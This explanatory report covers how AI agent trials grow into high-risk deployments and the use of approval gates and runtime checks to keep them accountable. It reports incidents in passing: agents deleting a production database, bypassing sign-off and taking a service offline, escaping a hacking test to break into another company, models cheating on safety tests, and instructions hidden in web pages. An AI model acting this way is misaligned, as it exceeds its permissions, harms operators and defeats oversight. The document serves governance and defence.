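# Governing AI experiments as they grow into high-risk applications, and who is accountable at each step

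## How a low-risk AI trial becomes a high-risk application

AI governance within an organisation is the set of rules, roles and checks that determine what an AI system may do and who is accountable for the results. Organisations often write these rules for a small trial. A team picks a task where mistakes would do little harm, a manager approves it, and someone is recorded as the owner. If the trial goes well, the organisation gives the system more work, more data and more customers, with fewer people checking its output. In time, it may use the system for a different job. By then the system may be high-risk, meaning it could seriously harm people's rights, safety or finances. (EU law also defines a "high-risk" category, which carries specific duties.) Often, the organisation has not updated the approval or the owner since the trial.

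Researchers disagree about when an organisation should have to make a new decision about an AI trial as it grows, and about who should be accountable once software takes steps that employees used to take.

### Agents and accountability

Both questions are hardest for AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions over several steps towards a goal. A program that drafts an email, chooses the recipients, sends it and uses the replies to write the next one is clearly an agent, while a program that only drafts an email on request is barely one.

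There is no generally agreed definition of an AI agent, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its guidance for companies that deploy agents. Version 1.5 of that guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (20 May 2026), is still a good place to start because it separates two properties that are easily confused, action-space and autonomy. An agent's action-space is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions on those tools. An agent that can change the customer database has a larger action-space than one that can only read it, and access to outside services enlarges the space further. Autonomy is how far an agent decides for itself how to act, without human approval. It depends on the agent's instructions (a fixed procedure leaves little to decide) and on how closely people are involved.

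An agent's autonomy and its action-space can grow independently. IMDA illustrates this with two versions of a software engineering agent. One can freely search and read any file but can't change anything, so it has a lot of autonomy but a small action-space. The other has a larger action-space, because it can browse the web and modify files, but less autonomy, because a person must approve each step. A reviewer who checks only whether a person still approves each step would miss the second agent gaining more tools.

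IMDA grades human involvement in four degrees:

1. Agent proposes, human operates. A person reviews and approves every action.
2. Agent and human collaborate. The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as making a payment, and the person can take over or pause the work at any time.
3. Agent operates, human approves. Approval is necessary only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount.
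4. Agent operates, human observes. The agent needs no approval while it works, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

As people become less involved, it becomes less clear whom to ask when something goes wrong. Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for an outcome, and it may fall on someone who did not cause it. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. Either can exist without the other. A head of marketing may have to account to the board for a mistake that harmed no customers, and a company may owe compensation for harm that none of its employees can explain.

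Neither duty can sensibly rest on the agent. Organisations have long been willing to give employees authority partly because employees have careers and reputations to lose. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents do not respond to such incentives or face penalties as people do. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the humans who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. It can still be difficult to identify the right human. According to Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026), teams consistently fail to settle whether an agent acts under its own identity, an employee's, or a mix of the two. After an incident, the logs may then show which tool the agent called but not who authorised the action.

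### Five kinds of transition

A transition is any change that increases an AI system's autonomy, the range of actions it can take or the consequences of those actions, or that gives it a new purpose. The five most important kinds are less human approval, more tools or data, more people affected, a new purpose, and a new underlying model.

A reduction in human approval is the easiest change to see. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public repositories, in which an agent failed in its dealings with people, into twelve kinds of failure. It also codes whether a person took part in each of the agent's contributions or the agent worked alone between points of human involvement. All twelve kinds appeared in both groups, but the groups differed in how much people could still do about the failure. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot kept telling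 a journalist in 2023 that it loved him, he could close the window. When Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025, the company founder found out only after the data was gone. The study relies on publicly reported cases, and its two bands of autonomy are coarse because incident reports seldom record approval settings. A bank therefore cannot use it to estimate how much more often things go wrong once approval stops, but it does give good reason to expect that the same mistake will be harder to stop and to undo.

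More tools or data enlarge the action-space even if the task stays small. Wang and colleagues cite Amazon's Kiro agent, which was assigned to fix a bug in 2025. It inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the two-person sign-off for production changes and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. IMDA's risk factors help explain why access matters so much. Permission to write as well as read, sensitive data and irreversible actions all increase the damage an error can do. A connection to outside systems also increases the potential damage, and it makes harm more likely because an attacker can hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads.

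An agent can also start affecting more people without any change to its software. If one message in a hundred contains an error, expanding a mailing from 5,000 customers to 2 million raises the number misinformed from 50 to 20,000, yet the engineers would have nothing new to test. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* makes the general point that an agent's authority can become inappropriate even if the agent doesn't change.

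A low-risk trial can also become high-risk when it takes on a new purpose. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and permissions from one task to the next, describes how a permission for one purpose silently broadens to cover another. A company might let an agent read customers' transactions to time its emails, and the agent could use the same access to work out who is running short of money. Only 72 of the 435 works in the survey deal with authority, and the survey found almost no mechanisms for withdrawing a permission or letting it expire.

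A new underlying model is the transition the organisation is least likely to have chosen. The provider (the organisation that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name) can replace the model while the deployer (the organisation that uses the system in its own work) changes no permissions. The new model may plan better, take more steps before it stops, or respond differently to the same instructions. IMDA lists model updates among the material changes that may require a full governance review, so they are natural candidates for a re-approval trigger, a change that cancels an earlier approval and requires a new one. But the trigger works only if someone notices the update. In *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services*, Rhea Saxena describes financial institutions that did not know a vendor had updated its system, and warns that the effect may go unnoticed until something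 goes wrong.

### How small changes add up

Saxena, who works at the Responsible AI Institute, an organisation that develops ways to assess AI systems, describes agents that handle payments. At first they only supported decisions, flagging anomalies and making recommendations, then waiting for a person to act. The institutions then relaxed the confirmation requirements because the system was reliable, raised the thresholds below which the agents could act alone because the business case was clear, and connected new APIs (interfaces through which one program operates another) because someone had approved a new use. After eighteen months the agents had the powers of a high-risk deployment, but the institutions still governed them as a cautious pilot. According to Saxena, "No one made the decision at all" to turn the pilot into a high-risk deployment.

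This is authority creep (not Saxena's term), the growth of an agent's powers through small changes that nobody assesses together. Each change had a decent reason. Reliability is evidence in favour of fewer confirmations, but it was shown by a system with narrower powers, so it is only weak evidence of how the agent will behave with larger sums and new connections.

The effects of separate changes also multiply. An agent's expected harm depends on how many people it reaches, how badly an error can hurt each of them, and what share of its errors gets past review. Suppose three changes, made months apart, each double a different one of these factors. Each reviewer sees only a doubling, which may be acceptable for a system that started out nearly harmless, but together the changes raise the expected harm eightfold.

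Saxena's account doesn't establish how common this is. It draws on a year of conversations with banks and payment networks but names none of them and gives no counts. The institute also has an interest in the problem, since it has a risk-classification tool designed to close this gap. The pattern is credible because Microsoft describes it too, from a computer security perspective. In its example, a team sets up an agent with a broad read-only role. The agent's work then expands to fixing the problems it finds, which requires write access, and the team grants more than it intended and moves on. Microsoft calls this scope creep "quiet, incremental, and rarely revisited". It adds that an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository can look low-risk at each connection, while the combined access lets it do things that no one authorised.

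According to *Pincer* (2026), which proposes a system for managing agents' permissions, a more ordinary cause is that users grant permissions under a deadline and rarely take them back. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, illustrates where this can lead with a hypothetical case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates the permissions only at launch. Other agents gradually come to trust its output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains all of the agent's permissions, and approves payments without setting off an alert.

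Authority creep differs from an agent overstepping its powers, though the two are easy to confuse. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) studies overstepping, in which an agent takes a series of steps during a single task that each look reasonable but ends up outside its authorisation. It might read records that the task does not require or send information to people who should not have it. Someone could catch this by comparing the agent's actions with its permissions. In Saxena's account, by contrast, the institutions themselves widened the permissions, so every action might pass the same comparison.

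### What marketing agents do in 2026

Marketing is an obvious place for a first AI trial because a weak headline does little damage and results can be measured within days. EMARKETER's *The next phase of bank marketing* reports an American Bankers Association survey of 116 bank marketers in which 50.4% used AI-powered marketing tools in 2026, up from 16.9% in 2024. The sample is small, and "AI-powered marketing tools" covers much simpler things than agents, but that broad wording is unlikely to explain a near-tripling in two years.

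The products range from assistants that act with the user's approval to systems that come close to running a department on their own. Google's Ask Advisor is closer to the first kind. *Meet Ask Advisor, your new AI-powered collaborator* (Google, 2026) describes an advertiser typing a request to find new customers for hair care products. The software then pulls the product details, sets up a campaign, writes headlines, and suggests keywords and images. According to Google's help page, it makes its suggested changes with the advertiser's approval, and the advertiser must check them for accuracy.

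Meta has opened its advertising system to other companies' agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. According to Meta's *Ads MCP Server* (2026), a connected agent can create and edit campaigns and run A/B tests, experiments that show different versions of an advert to different groups. Amazon Ads' *What is agentic AI?*, a guide that is also a sales page, describes agents that launch campaigns, test variations and allocate budget without approval for every tactical decision.

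Choosing offers is the newest step. In June 2026, Salesforce, which makes customer-management software, was piloting a Marketing Goals Agent. The marketer sets a goal, a budget and limits on the agent's autonomy. The agent then builds the audience, launches the campaign, adjusts the mix of channels and adapts the offers as customers respond. At least one bank already has a similarly ambitious system, though it may not use agents. iTnews' *NAB readies to scale AI-based customer interaction* describes a system at National Australia Bank that draws on 3,500 AI models and can suggest more than 400 "next-best actions" to customers.

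There are only forecasts of how far this will go, mostly from interested parties. The consultancy BCG projects that in a "mature" version of agent-led marketing, agents choosing in real time, rather than planned campaigns, will generate 70% to 80% of customer contacts. Amazon Ads cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that 45% of organisations will orchestrate agents at scale by 2030.

Meta's permission settings for agents may matter more for governance than any of these numbers. Advertisers can set rules for what an agent may do in their accounts, and since July 2026 developers can set those rules by program, across many accounts at once. *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* (Levitan and Patel, 2026) suggests starting an account as read-only or approval-required and widening the permissions "as confidence grows". That is reasonable advice, and setting rules by program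 also makes it easier to apply one strict policy everywhere. But it also means that a low-risk trial can become a high-risk application through a change to one setting, without a new purchase or a meeting where someone might object.

### An invented bank and its marketing agent

In this invented example, a bank's marketing department starts a trial of an agent that drafts emails. A campaign manager signs the approval and becomes the agent's owner in the bank's records. Over the next two years, the bank extends the agent's work four times and the personnel department borrows it once, but nobody updates the records.

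| Stage | What the agent does | Human involvement, on IMDA's scale | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drafts marketing emails, which staff send | Agent proposes, human operates | (starting point) |
| 2 | Sends emails to 5,000 customers after a manager approves each batch | Agent and human collaborate | New tool, less approval |
| 3 | Moves up to €2,000 a day between advertising channels without approval | Agent operates, human approves (above the ceiling) | New tool, less approval |
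| 4 | Picks offers for 2 million customers | Agent operates, human observes | More people, more data, less approval |
| 5 | Decides who is pre-approved for credit | Agent operates, human observes | New purpose |
| Side branch from stage 3 | Spends the personnel department's budget for job adverts | As at stage 3 | New purpose |

A new underlying model has no row of its own, because the provider could replace the model at any stage.

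At stage 1, the agent's draft might give the wrong interest rate or promise something the bank does not offer. It harms nobody until an employee sends it, and that employee would have to explain why they sent it.

In stage 2, the agent can send emails. IMDA counts sending communications among irreversible actions. The manager who approves each batch is now accountable for 5,000 messages, very likely after reading only a handful. If the agent tailors each message, a mistake that affects only customers with joint accounts could appear only in messages the manager never opened.

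At stage 3, the agent moves money before anyone reviews the decision. A limit of €2,000 a day contains the damage from one bad day, but it protects much less against a repeated mistake, since it allows €730,000 of transfers in a year. For example, the agent might keep funding a channel that produces plenty of cheap clicks and hardly any customers. No one approves the individual transfers, so whoever set the ceiling and the goal, presumably the head of marketing, has to answer for them. Industry documents disagree on whether this step is routine. Amazon Ads treats shifting budget as ordinary work for an agent. BCG would keep budget allocation with people, though the same article has an agent continuously reallocating marketing resources, so its division of work between people and agents is less clear than it first looks.

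At stage 4, the agent's offers may form a harmful pattern even if each one looks normal. The agent could find that customers who are short of money respond well to expensive loans and send them more loan offers, or it could show the best savings rates mainly in wealthy districts. No employee would have chosen either outcome. The board would turn to the head of marketing, who could explain the agent's goal but perhaps not why a particular customer got a particular offer. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, issued by six agencies, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A bank that followed it would have stopped before stage 4.

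Stage 5 makes the agent's mistakes more serious, though it may look like a minor extension because a pre-approved loan is in a sense one more offer. A poor choice used to mean an irrelevant email, but now it can determine who gets credit easily. The agent might pass over people who could afford a loan, and they may never learn that a decision was made about them. It might also pre-approve people who cannot repay, particularly if it still relies on data that the bank gathered to predict who will click. Credit decisions also have a legal status that marketing emails lack. A regulator would question the bank's credit-risk and compliance staff, who knew the agent as a marketing tool and may never have examined it, while the bank's records would list the campaign manager as the person responsible.

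The side branch takes even less effort. The personnel department uses the stage 3 agent, with its code and ceiling unchanged, to divide money for job adverts among channels. The agent moves the budget to wherever responses cost least. If that means responses from young men, more of the adverts will appear where young men see them, and older people and women may never hear of the vacancy, in which case they won't complain. The law treats job adverts differently from adverts for savings accounts, but nobody in marketing had reason to check, and personnel assumed that a tool already in use had passed whatever review it needed. The head of personnel chose the new use, but the campaign manager owns the agent on paper, so each could honestly say the other was responsible.

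## The view that each increase in an agent's authority needs fresh approval

Authority creep happens because nobody has to decide on the overall change, so one remedy is to require that decision. A gate is a point that a system may not pass until a named person has approved it on stated evidence. Supporters of gates want one at every increase in an agent's authority, because an approval covers only the powers that the approver considered. The campaign manager who approved an agent to draft emails never considered whether it should choose offers for 2 million customers, so the bank cannot rely on that approval at stage 4.

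Wrongly delaying an expansion also does much less harm than wrongly approving one. A bank that delays a good expansion by a month loses a month of benefit and can then go ahead. If it approves a bad one, it may be unable to undo the result, for example when customers have already acted on emails it sent. Gates also make someone responsible for the whole change. In the payment systems that Saxena describes, someone would have had to either approve the resulting high-risk system by name or refuse it.

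### Guidance that supports gates

Guidance issued in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies gives this view its most cautious official support. It recommends limiting agents to low-risk tasks and expanding their access and autonomy in phases. Organisations should evaluate an agent continuously and use the results to widen its scope or, after failures, to take back access. The guidance also calls for controls to stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into higher-risk work on its own. Under the guidance, the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide when a person must approve an action, and the agent may not change its own privileges.

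These recommendations partly conflict, because an organisation that keeps widening an agent's access will eventually move beyond low-risk work. The agencies probably want the phases to stay within low-risk work for now, because they expect agents to behave unexpectedly until security practices and evaluation methods mature. If so, the bank could approve its agent to move from drafting emails to sending them, but not yet to making credit decisions. The agencies give no data on whether phased deployments fail less often.

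The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), written with the consultancy Capgemini, is more permissive. It proposes "progressive" governance, which the Forum's later article *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) explains as safeguards that expand with an agent's scope. An agent's autonomy should depend on the context, the risks and the maturity of the organisation using it.

The World Economic Forum's playbook *AI Agents in Action* (May 2026) turns this idea into a procedure. It gives every deployment a written record of what the agent may do, who answers for it and what evidence supports it. Both the deployment's owner and a separate risk owner must approve the design, and "promotion gates" set the evidence required before the agent gains more authority. The agent must be re-authorised if its scope, context, tools or authority change, if an incident occurs, or if its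 behaviour drifts. The procedure also applies to an agent that an employee builds informally, once it touches company systems, works across teams or takes actions with serious consequences. Each record covers one workflow, so the bank's personnel department could not have used the marketing agent on marketing's approval alone.

Organizations can use the Responsible AI Institute's TrustX Agent Risk Classification to help decide how demanding a gate should be. Saxena explains that it scores an agent on twelve dimensions in four categories, which cover how freely the agent decides, what its actions can affect, how persistent and controllable it is, and how sensitive its data are. The scores place the agent in a low, medium or high tier. A material change in its action authority, tool access or data reach triggers a new classification.

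The institute scores an agent on what it can do rather than what its owner says it is for, which is a sensible guard against optimistic descriptions. But the three triggers leave gaps. The personnel department borrowed the marketing agent unchanged, so none of the three may have applied, whereas the Forum's trigger for a change of context would have. Replacing the model could also fail to set off any of the three, although Saxena warns about unannounced vendor updates in the same article.

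### What a working gate specifies

An approval that says only "cleared for the next phase" leaves almost everything open. A working gate specifies the class of action, the evidence, the approver, an expiry date, the re-approval triggers and a way back. For the invented bank's move to stage 4, it might look like this:

| Part of the gate | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Class of action | Choosing among twelve approved savings and card offers for existing customers; loans and credit decisions are excluded |
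| Evidence | The agent's choices as they stood before staff corrected them, broken down by customers' age and income |
| Approvers | The head of marketing and a risk manager who does not share marketing's targets |
| First step | 50,000 customers |
| Expiry | After six months, the agent loses access to the mailing system |
| Re-approval triggers | A new model, tool, data source, purpose or customer group; a larger mailing; any serious error |
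| Way back | Staff approve each batch again, within one day of a decision to retreat |

The class of action comes first because a good record in one kind of work is weak evidence of how an agent will perform in another. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has restarted a service hundreds of times without trouble. That record is no evidence that the agent can safely replace the passwords and keys other systems depend on, where a mistake could lock the operators out.

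Permission to look up information can easily become permission to make commitments to customers. *Designing Decision Rights for Agentic AI*, by Subbarayalu, a consultant at PwC, describes an insurer's agent that had access to product information and told a customer in writing that their policy included an add-on it did not include. A human reviewer caught the mistake three weeks later. Subbarayalu would let such an agent read and summarise freely but require a named person to approve any written confirmation of what a customer is entitled to. The insurer is unnamed, so outsiders cannot check the details, but a bank's marketing agent could easily make the same mistake with an interest rate.

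The evidence for giving an agent more authority has to include the proposals that staff rejected or corrected. Jarmak points out that a reviewer who fixes every proposal before approving it produces a 100% approval rate, yet the agent would repeat all those errors if it acted without review. Thresholds borrowed from elsewhere can't replace this evidence. Jarmak traces one suggested cutoff, expanding the agent's authority after about 95% of its proposals pass unmodified, to a single practitioner's article that reports no measurements to support it.

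An expiry date guards against forgotten agents. Subbarayalu describes a campaign agent that kept running for three months after its campaign ended, with access to live customer data, because nobody shut it down. Reducing an agent's authority needs as much care as increasing it. The Forum's playbook requires teams to test, before an agent goes live, that they can pause it, revoke its access and reverse its changes. The bank also needs staff to resume approvals. If marketing has reassigned everyone who used to approve batches, it cannot meet the table's one-day limit for returning to stage 2.

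### A gate must be able to stop the agent

Suppose the risk manager refuses the move to stage 4, but the mailing system still accepts the agent's credentials and has no connection to the approval record. The agent can still write to 2 million customers that evening, so the gate records the decision without enforcing it. To enforce it, the bank has to make something the agent needs depend on approval. For example, it could issue credentials for the larger mailing list only after approval and have them stop working on the expiry date.

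Jarmak discovered this fault firsthand after building a queue for decisions that an agent was not allowed to make alone. An audit found ways around the queue. Some scripts carried on when a required component was missing, and some commands ran without the check they were supposed to pass. The system could still report that a person had given approval.

Organisations can look for such faults by testing a gate in a copy of the system. They can refuse an approval, let another time out, and switch off the component that does the checking, to see whether the agent acts anyway. Jarmak acknowledges that there is no strong empirical evidence on how well human gates work, and one engineer's audit cannot show how often they fail. But even if such failures are rare, an approver whose refusal changes nothing has no control, however carefully they read the evidence.

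### How much a clean trial proves

Most advocates of approval gates say that an agent should earn its authority. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages, from agents that only advise to agents that act within audited limits, with each promotion based on demonstrated reliability. The paper illustrates the scheme with a customer email agent but does not test it. The harder problem is determining how much reliability a trial can demonstrate.

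Suppose the bank's agent sends 5,000 messages at stage 2 and nobody finds a serious error. Let p be the true probability that a message contains one. If the messages are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another no more likely, the probability that all 5,000 are clean is (1 − p)^5,000. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^5,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/5,000 = 0.06%.

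The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the same shortcut works for any large sample that contains no errors. If the true error rate were above 0.06%, a run of 5,000 with no errors would happen less than 5% of the time.

At 2 million messages, a rate of 0.06% means 1,200 serious errors, such as giving a customer the wrong interest rate. This is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero, but a trial with no observed errors does not rule out 1,200. To lower the limit to 10 errors in 2 million messages, the bank would need 600,000 messages without a serious error.

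This arithmetic supports expanding in steps. If the bank goes from 5,000 customers to 50,000, the same bound implies at most 30 serious errors. A clean run of 50,000 lowers the bound to 0.006%, so expanding to 500,000 again risks at most 30 errors. After another clean run, expanding to the full 2 million would risk about 12. The bank can still reach all 2 million customers this way, but it exposes far fewer of them to an undiscovered fault and can stop at any step.

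The steps help only if serious errors are detected. If staff check a random 1,000 of the 50,000 messages and find nothing wrong, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.3%. Customers will report some errors, such as a wrong name or a broken promise, but they won't report a better offer they never received.

It is also doubtful that the messages are independent. If the agent built its 5,000 messages from 50 templates, and a mistake in a template appears in every message based on it, the trial is closer to 50 observations than to 5,000, and the bound rises to about 6%.

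Even the original 0.06% does not apply to stage 4, because the trial measured the agent together with its human approver. Jarmak observes that a record produced by one reviewer describes the reviewer and the system as a pair. If the bank's manager read every message and caught nine in ten serious errors, the agent could have made up to ten times as many as customers saw. That would raise the limit to 0.6%, or 12,000 errors in 2 million messages once approval stops. If the manager read only a handful of messages, there may be no known errors mainly because nobody checked for them.

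The task also changes between stages 2 and 4. A serious error at stage 2 is a false statement in an email, but at stage 4 it may be a pattern across accurate messages, such as expensive loans going mostly to people who are short of money. Accurate emails at stage 2, however many there are, don't show that this risk is low. To assess it, the bank would need to let the agent choose offers without sending them, then compare its uncorrected choices across groups of customers.

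Jarmak argues that when an unacceptable failure is so rare that a deployment could never plausibly accumulate enough observations to detect it, the agent cannot earn more authority through its record, however clean. For irreversible actions with wide effects, Jarmak would always require human approval.

### An experiment with adverts made by people and AI agents

The best evidence on marketing agents comes from a large randomised experiment, which shows that good results can leave the main risks unmeasured. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, assigned 2,234 people in the United States to work with either another person or an AI agent. Each team had 40 minutes to make adverts for a think tank's annual report. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could send messages, write and edit text, and choose or generate images. It could do everything a human partner could except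 submit an advert.

The teams made 11,024 adverts, and a separate group of 1,168 people rated them. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the adverts on the social network X, where the adverts got 4.9 million impressions and 7,546 clicks over 20 days. According to the October 2026 revision of the paper, people working with an agent produced 50% more adverts each than people working in human pairs. Raters scored the agent group's text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and its images 0.14 points lower. On X, the two groups' adverts did not differ significantly in click-through rate, cost per click or the time people spent reading the report.

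This is encouraging for a bank at stage 1. The agents made people more productive than working in pairs did, though nobody in the experiment worked alone. The adverts did no worse with the public. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might well do better, particularly with images.

But a bank could not use these results to justify stage 4. Raters judged whether the text was clear, relevant and engaging, but nobody checked whether it was true. The measures on X did not cover accuracy either. An advert that promised a savings rate the bank does not pay might attract more clicks at a lower cost, and so look like a success. The experiment also did not examine whether some groups of people missed out, which is the main worry when an agent chooses who sees a loan offer or a job advert. Before the test on X, Ju and Aral removed eight adverts that might have broken content rules, such as those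 on violent or sexual material. They were right to do so, but it means the field results describe adverts that people had already screened.

The adverts made with agents were also more alike. Ju and Aral treat this as a loss of creative variety, but similar outputs may also share mistakes, which would weaken the independence assumption behind the 0.06% bound.

The experiment also gives some evidence of how people hand over work without formally deciding to. Participants with an AI partner made 73% fewer direct edits to the text, and after they praised the agent's work, its share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points within minutes. This is harmless in a 40-minute session about adverts, but Ju and Aral caution that their findings may apply less well to decisions where mistakes are serious and irreversible.

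### Why a new model should reopen the approval

A change of model should itself require fresh approval because agents with the same permissions can behave very differently. For example, one model might cheat in 8% of test runs and another in 60% of runs on the same tests.

If a bank switched from the first model to the second, perhaps for speed or cost, the agent's permissions would stay the same, but its new model would be one that cheated 7.5 times as often in those tests. A marketing agent might cheat by counting existing customers as new ones to meet its target. The tests would not predict how often this would happen unless they closely resembled the bank's own tasks. But with a gap that wide, a record of no cheating with the first model would be weak evidence about the second.

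A lower rate of cheating would not settle the matter either, because an upgraded model could cheat less often and still be more dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. AISI treats its results as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reviews the models' actions may miss some cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI also warns that cheating could have worse consequences as models become more capable, even if the rate stays constant, because a better model may find methods that are harder to detect and do more harm.

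Jarmak would also require fresh approval when an agent's instructions or the software around the model change, since a track record describes only one configuration. Re-approval need not mean repeating the whole trial. Under the Forum's playbook, teams tie their test results to a specific version and keep the tests for later use. The bank could then run a new model through the same tests and compare the results before any customer received a message.

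### Delay, box-ticking and small steps

Gates add work, and the most common complaint about them is that they are slow. The Forum offers no data for its claim that its procedure leads to faster deployment. But a gate applies to a change in the agent's powers, not to each action, so the bank's agent would have needed only five approvals in two years, four for the extensions and one for the personnel department. A bank can also get much of the help with drafting before the riskier gates, while people still control what goes out. Ju and Aral found their 50% gain in productivity with agents that could not submit adverts.

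Delay matters more when waiting does harm, such as when an agent needs wider powers to block a wave of fraud. Jarmak would let people bypass a check in an emergency if they record who bypassed it, why, how far the exception extends and what must happen afterwards. Without that record, staff under pressure could treat every deadline as an emergency.

Box-ticking is a more serious problem. An approver who wants to please a colleague can sign anything, so a form with seven entries can be as meaningless as a form with one. Gates are somewhat better than approving every batch, because they are rare enough for reviewers to avoid fatigue. The wording of the question also matters. Jarmak contrasts asking whether someone has reviewed a change, which they can answer with a tick, with asking which test shows that a particular safeguard still holds. The bank could ask how many serious errors the agent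 made before staff corrected them, and which customers those errors affected, because an approver would struggle to answer without reading the evidence.

The bank should also count how often its gates lead to a refusal or a narrower approval. If 50 requests in a row pass unchanged, the gates may be a formality, or teams may have learned to bring only well-prepared requests. None of this guarantees good judgement. The guidance also doesn't compare organisations that use gates with similar ones that don't, so the case for gates rests on reasoning and on failures like those Saxena describes.

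Finally, a team can avoid re-approval by splitting a large change into small ones. Suppose the bank requires re-approval for any increase of more than 25% in the agent's daily spending ceiling. Marketing could raise the €2,000 ceiling by 20% five times and reach almost €5,000 without triggering a review. The bank can prevent this by measuring each change against the last approved ceiling rather than the previous setting. The first increase, to €2,400, would still not need approval, but the second, to €2,880, would, because it is 44% above the approved ceiling.

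If separate changes double the audience, the possible loss per customer and the share of errors that reviewers miss, expected harm increases eightfold, and a ceiling on any one of these would not capture that increase. Someone therefore has to keep one log of all changes since the last approval, whatever their kind, and assess them together. The Forum's versioned record could serve as this log if people enter the changes.

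The bank's staff may not notice a change that calls for fresh approval. A provider can replace a model without telling its customers, and an employee may not realise that a new setting counts as a change. The approval's expiry date gives some protection because it does not depend on anyone noticing. Even so, the bank could use the changed agent for up to six months under an approval that no longer fits it.

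## The view that rules should be checked at every action

An expiry date limits how long an outdated approval lasts, but the agent keeps acting until then. Supporters of runtime checks want a control that works in the meantime. A runtime check automatically tests each action against rules just before it happens. If the bank caps its agent's transfers between advertising channels at €2,000 a day, software checks every transfer against the cap.

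The main argument for this view is that an approval is based on the system as it was at launch, but the system's tools, data and model change afterwards. An approval gate catches these changes only if someone notices them and asks for a review. A runtime check applies to the next action, even if nobody at the bank knows that the provider has replaced the model. It also blocks a transfer that breaks the cap whether the model misinterpreted its goal or an attacker hid instructions in a web page.

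Agents also act faster than people can review their actions. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an agent that escaped from an internal OpenAI test of hacking skills in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. A reviewer spending one minute on each would have needed 293 hours, while software could have checked them all. But OpenAI was already relying on technical containment, and the agent got out through a vulnerability nobody knew about. A runtime check stops only the actions that pass through it, so the bank would have to look for ways around it, as Jarmak did with the approval queue.

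DeBardeleben argues that the process that proposes an action should not be its sole approver and auditor. Runtime checks follow this principle by running in separate software. The six cyber agencies' guidance likewise recommends evaluating the rules at each tool call, not only when the agent starts up.

### How AgenticRei tests an action

Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, present a design called AgenticRei. Suppose the bank's agent wants to move €500 to search advertising. AgenticRei would handle the request in four steps:

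1. Software between the agent and its tools intercepts the request and reduces it to who is acting, what the action is and what it affects. Here, that is the marketing agent, a transfer and the search budget. The software also collects any credentials, such as a signed approval, and discards those from issuers the rules do not trust.
2. A rule engine outside the AI model compares the request with written rules. It can permit the action, prohibit it, or refuse it by default because no rule permits it. A crash or a timeout in the engine also leads to refusal.
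3. If the engine permits the transfer, the software lets it go ahead and attaches any duties that come with the permission. Otherwise it blocks the transfer and tells the agent which kind of violation occurred. The model has no part in the decision.
4. The software records which rule matched, whose credentials the agent presented and a digital fingerprint of the rule set. An investigator can later establish which version of the rules applied.

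Ordinary access control only allows or refuses an action. The design's main addition is to attach duties to permissions. In one of the paper's examples, an agent may install software on a company machine but must notify the chief information security officer. AgenticRei can guarantee that this duty exists, but not that the agent will fulfil it. It registers the duty with a deadline and raises an alarm if the agent misses it.

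Joshi and colleagues measured the delay on a single machine. Each check took less than 10 milliseconds, mostly for communication between programs. At 10 milliseconds each, checking 2 million offers one after another would take about five and a half hours, and the bank could shorten this by running several checks at once. Delay is therefore a weak objection to runtime checks in marketing. But AgenticRei is a prototype. It recognises trusted issuers by matching their identity instead of verifying digital signatures, and it is still being connected to commercial agent software.

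The paper's most ambitious proposal addresses authority creep, for which it cites Saxena's account of payment agents whose thresholds rose until they had the powers of a high-risk system. In AgenticRei, the threshold above which an agent needs approval is one of the written rules, so raising it leaves a record. Joshi and colleagues also want lower authorities to be able to add rules but not override those set by higher ones. The bank's marketing department could then cut the daily cap to €1,500 on its own, but would need the risk department's authorisation to raise it to €3,000. The paper describes a formal procedure for this as an open problem, so for now the design records a higher threshold but doesn't settle who may approve it.

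### Permissions, tested rules and prompts

An organisation can put the same limit in an agent's permissions, in a rule that software tests, or in the prompt, the written instructions that the model reads. The differences matter because only the prompt relies on the model to comply. For the bank's agent, the options might look like this:

| The bank's limit | Built into permissions | Rule tested by software | Instruction in a prompt |
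|---|---|---|---|
| Move at most €2,000 a day | The agent draws on a balance that staff top up to €2,000 each night | Software adds each transfer to the day's total and refuses any that would exceed the cap | "Never move more than €2,000 a day" |
| No loan offers to customers in arrears | The agent's customer list leaves them out | Software compares the recipients of each loan offer with the arrears list | "Do not offer loans to customers in arrears" |
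| A log entry for every transfer | The only tool that can move money writes the entry itself | Software refuses a transfer that has no entry | "Record every transfer you make" |

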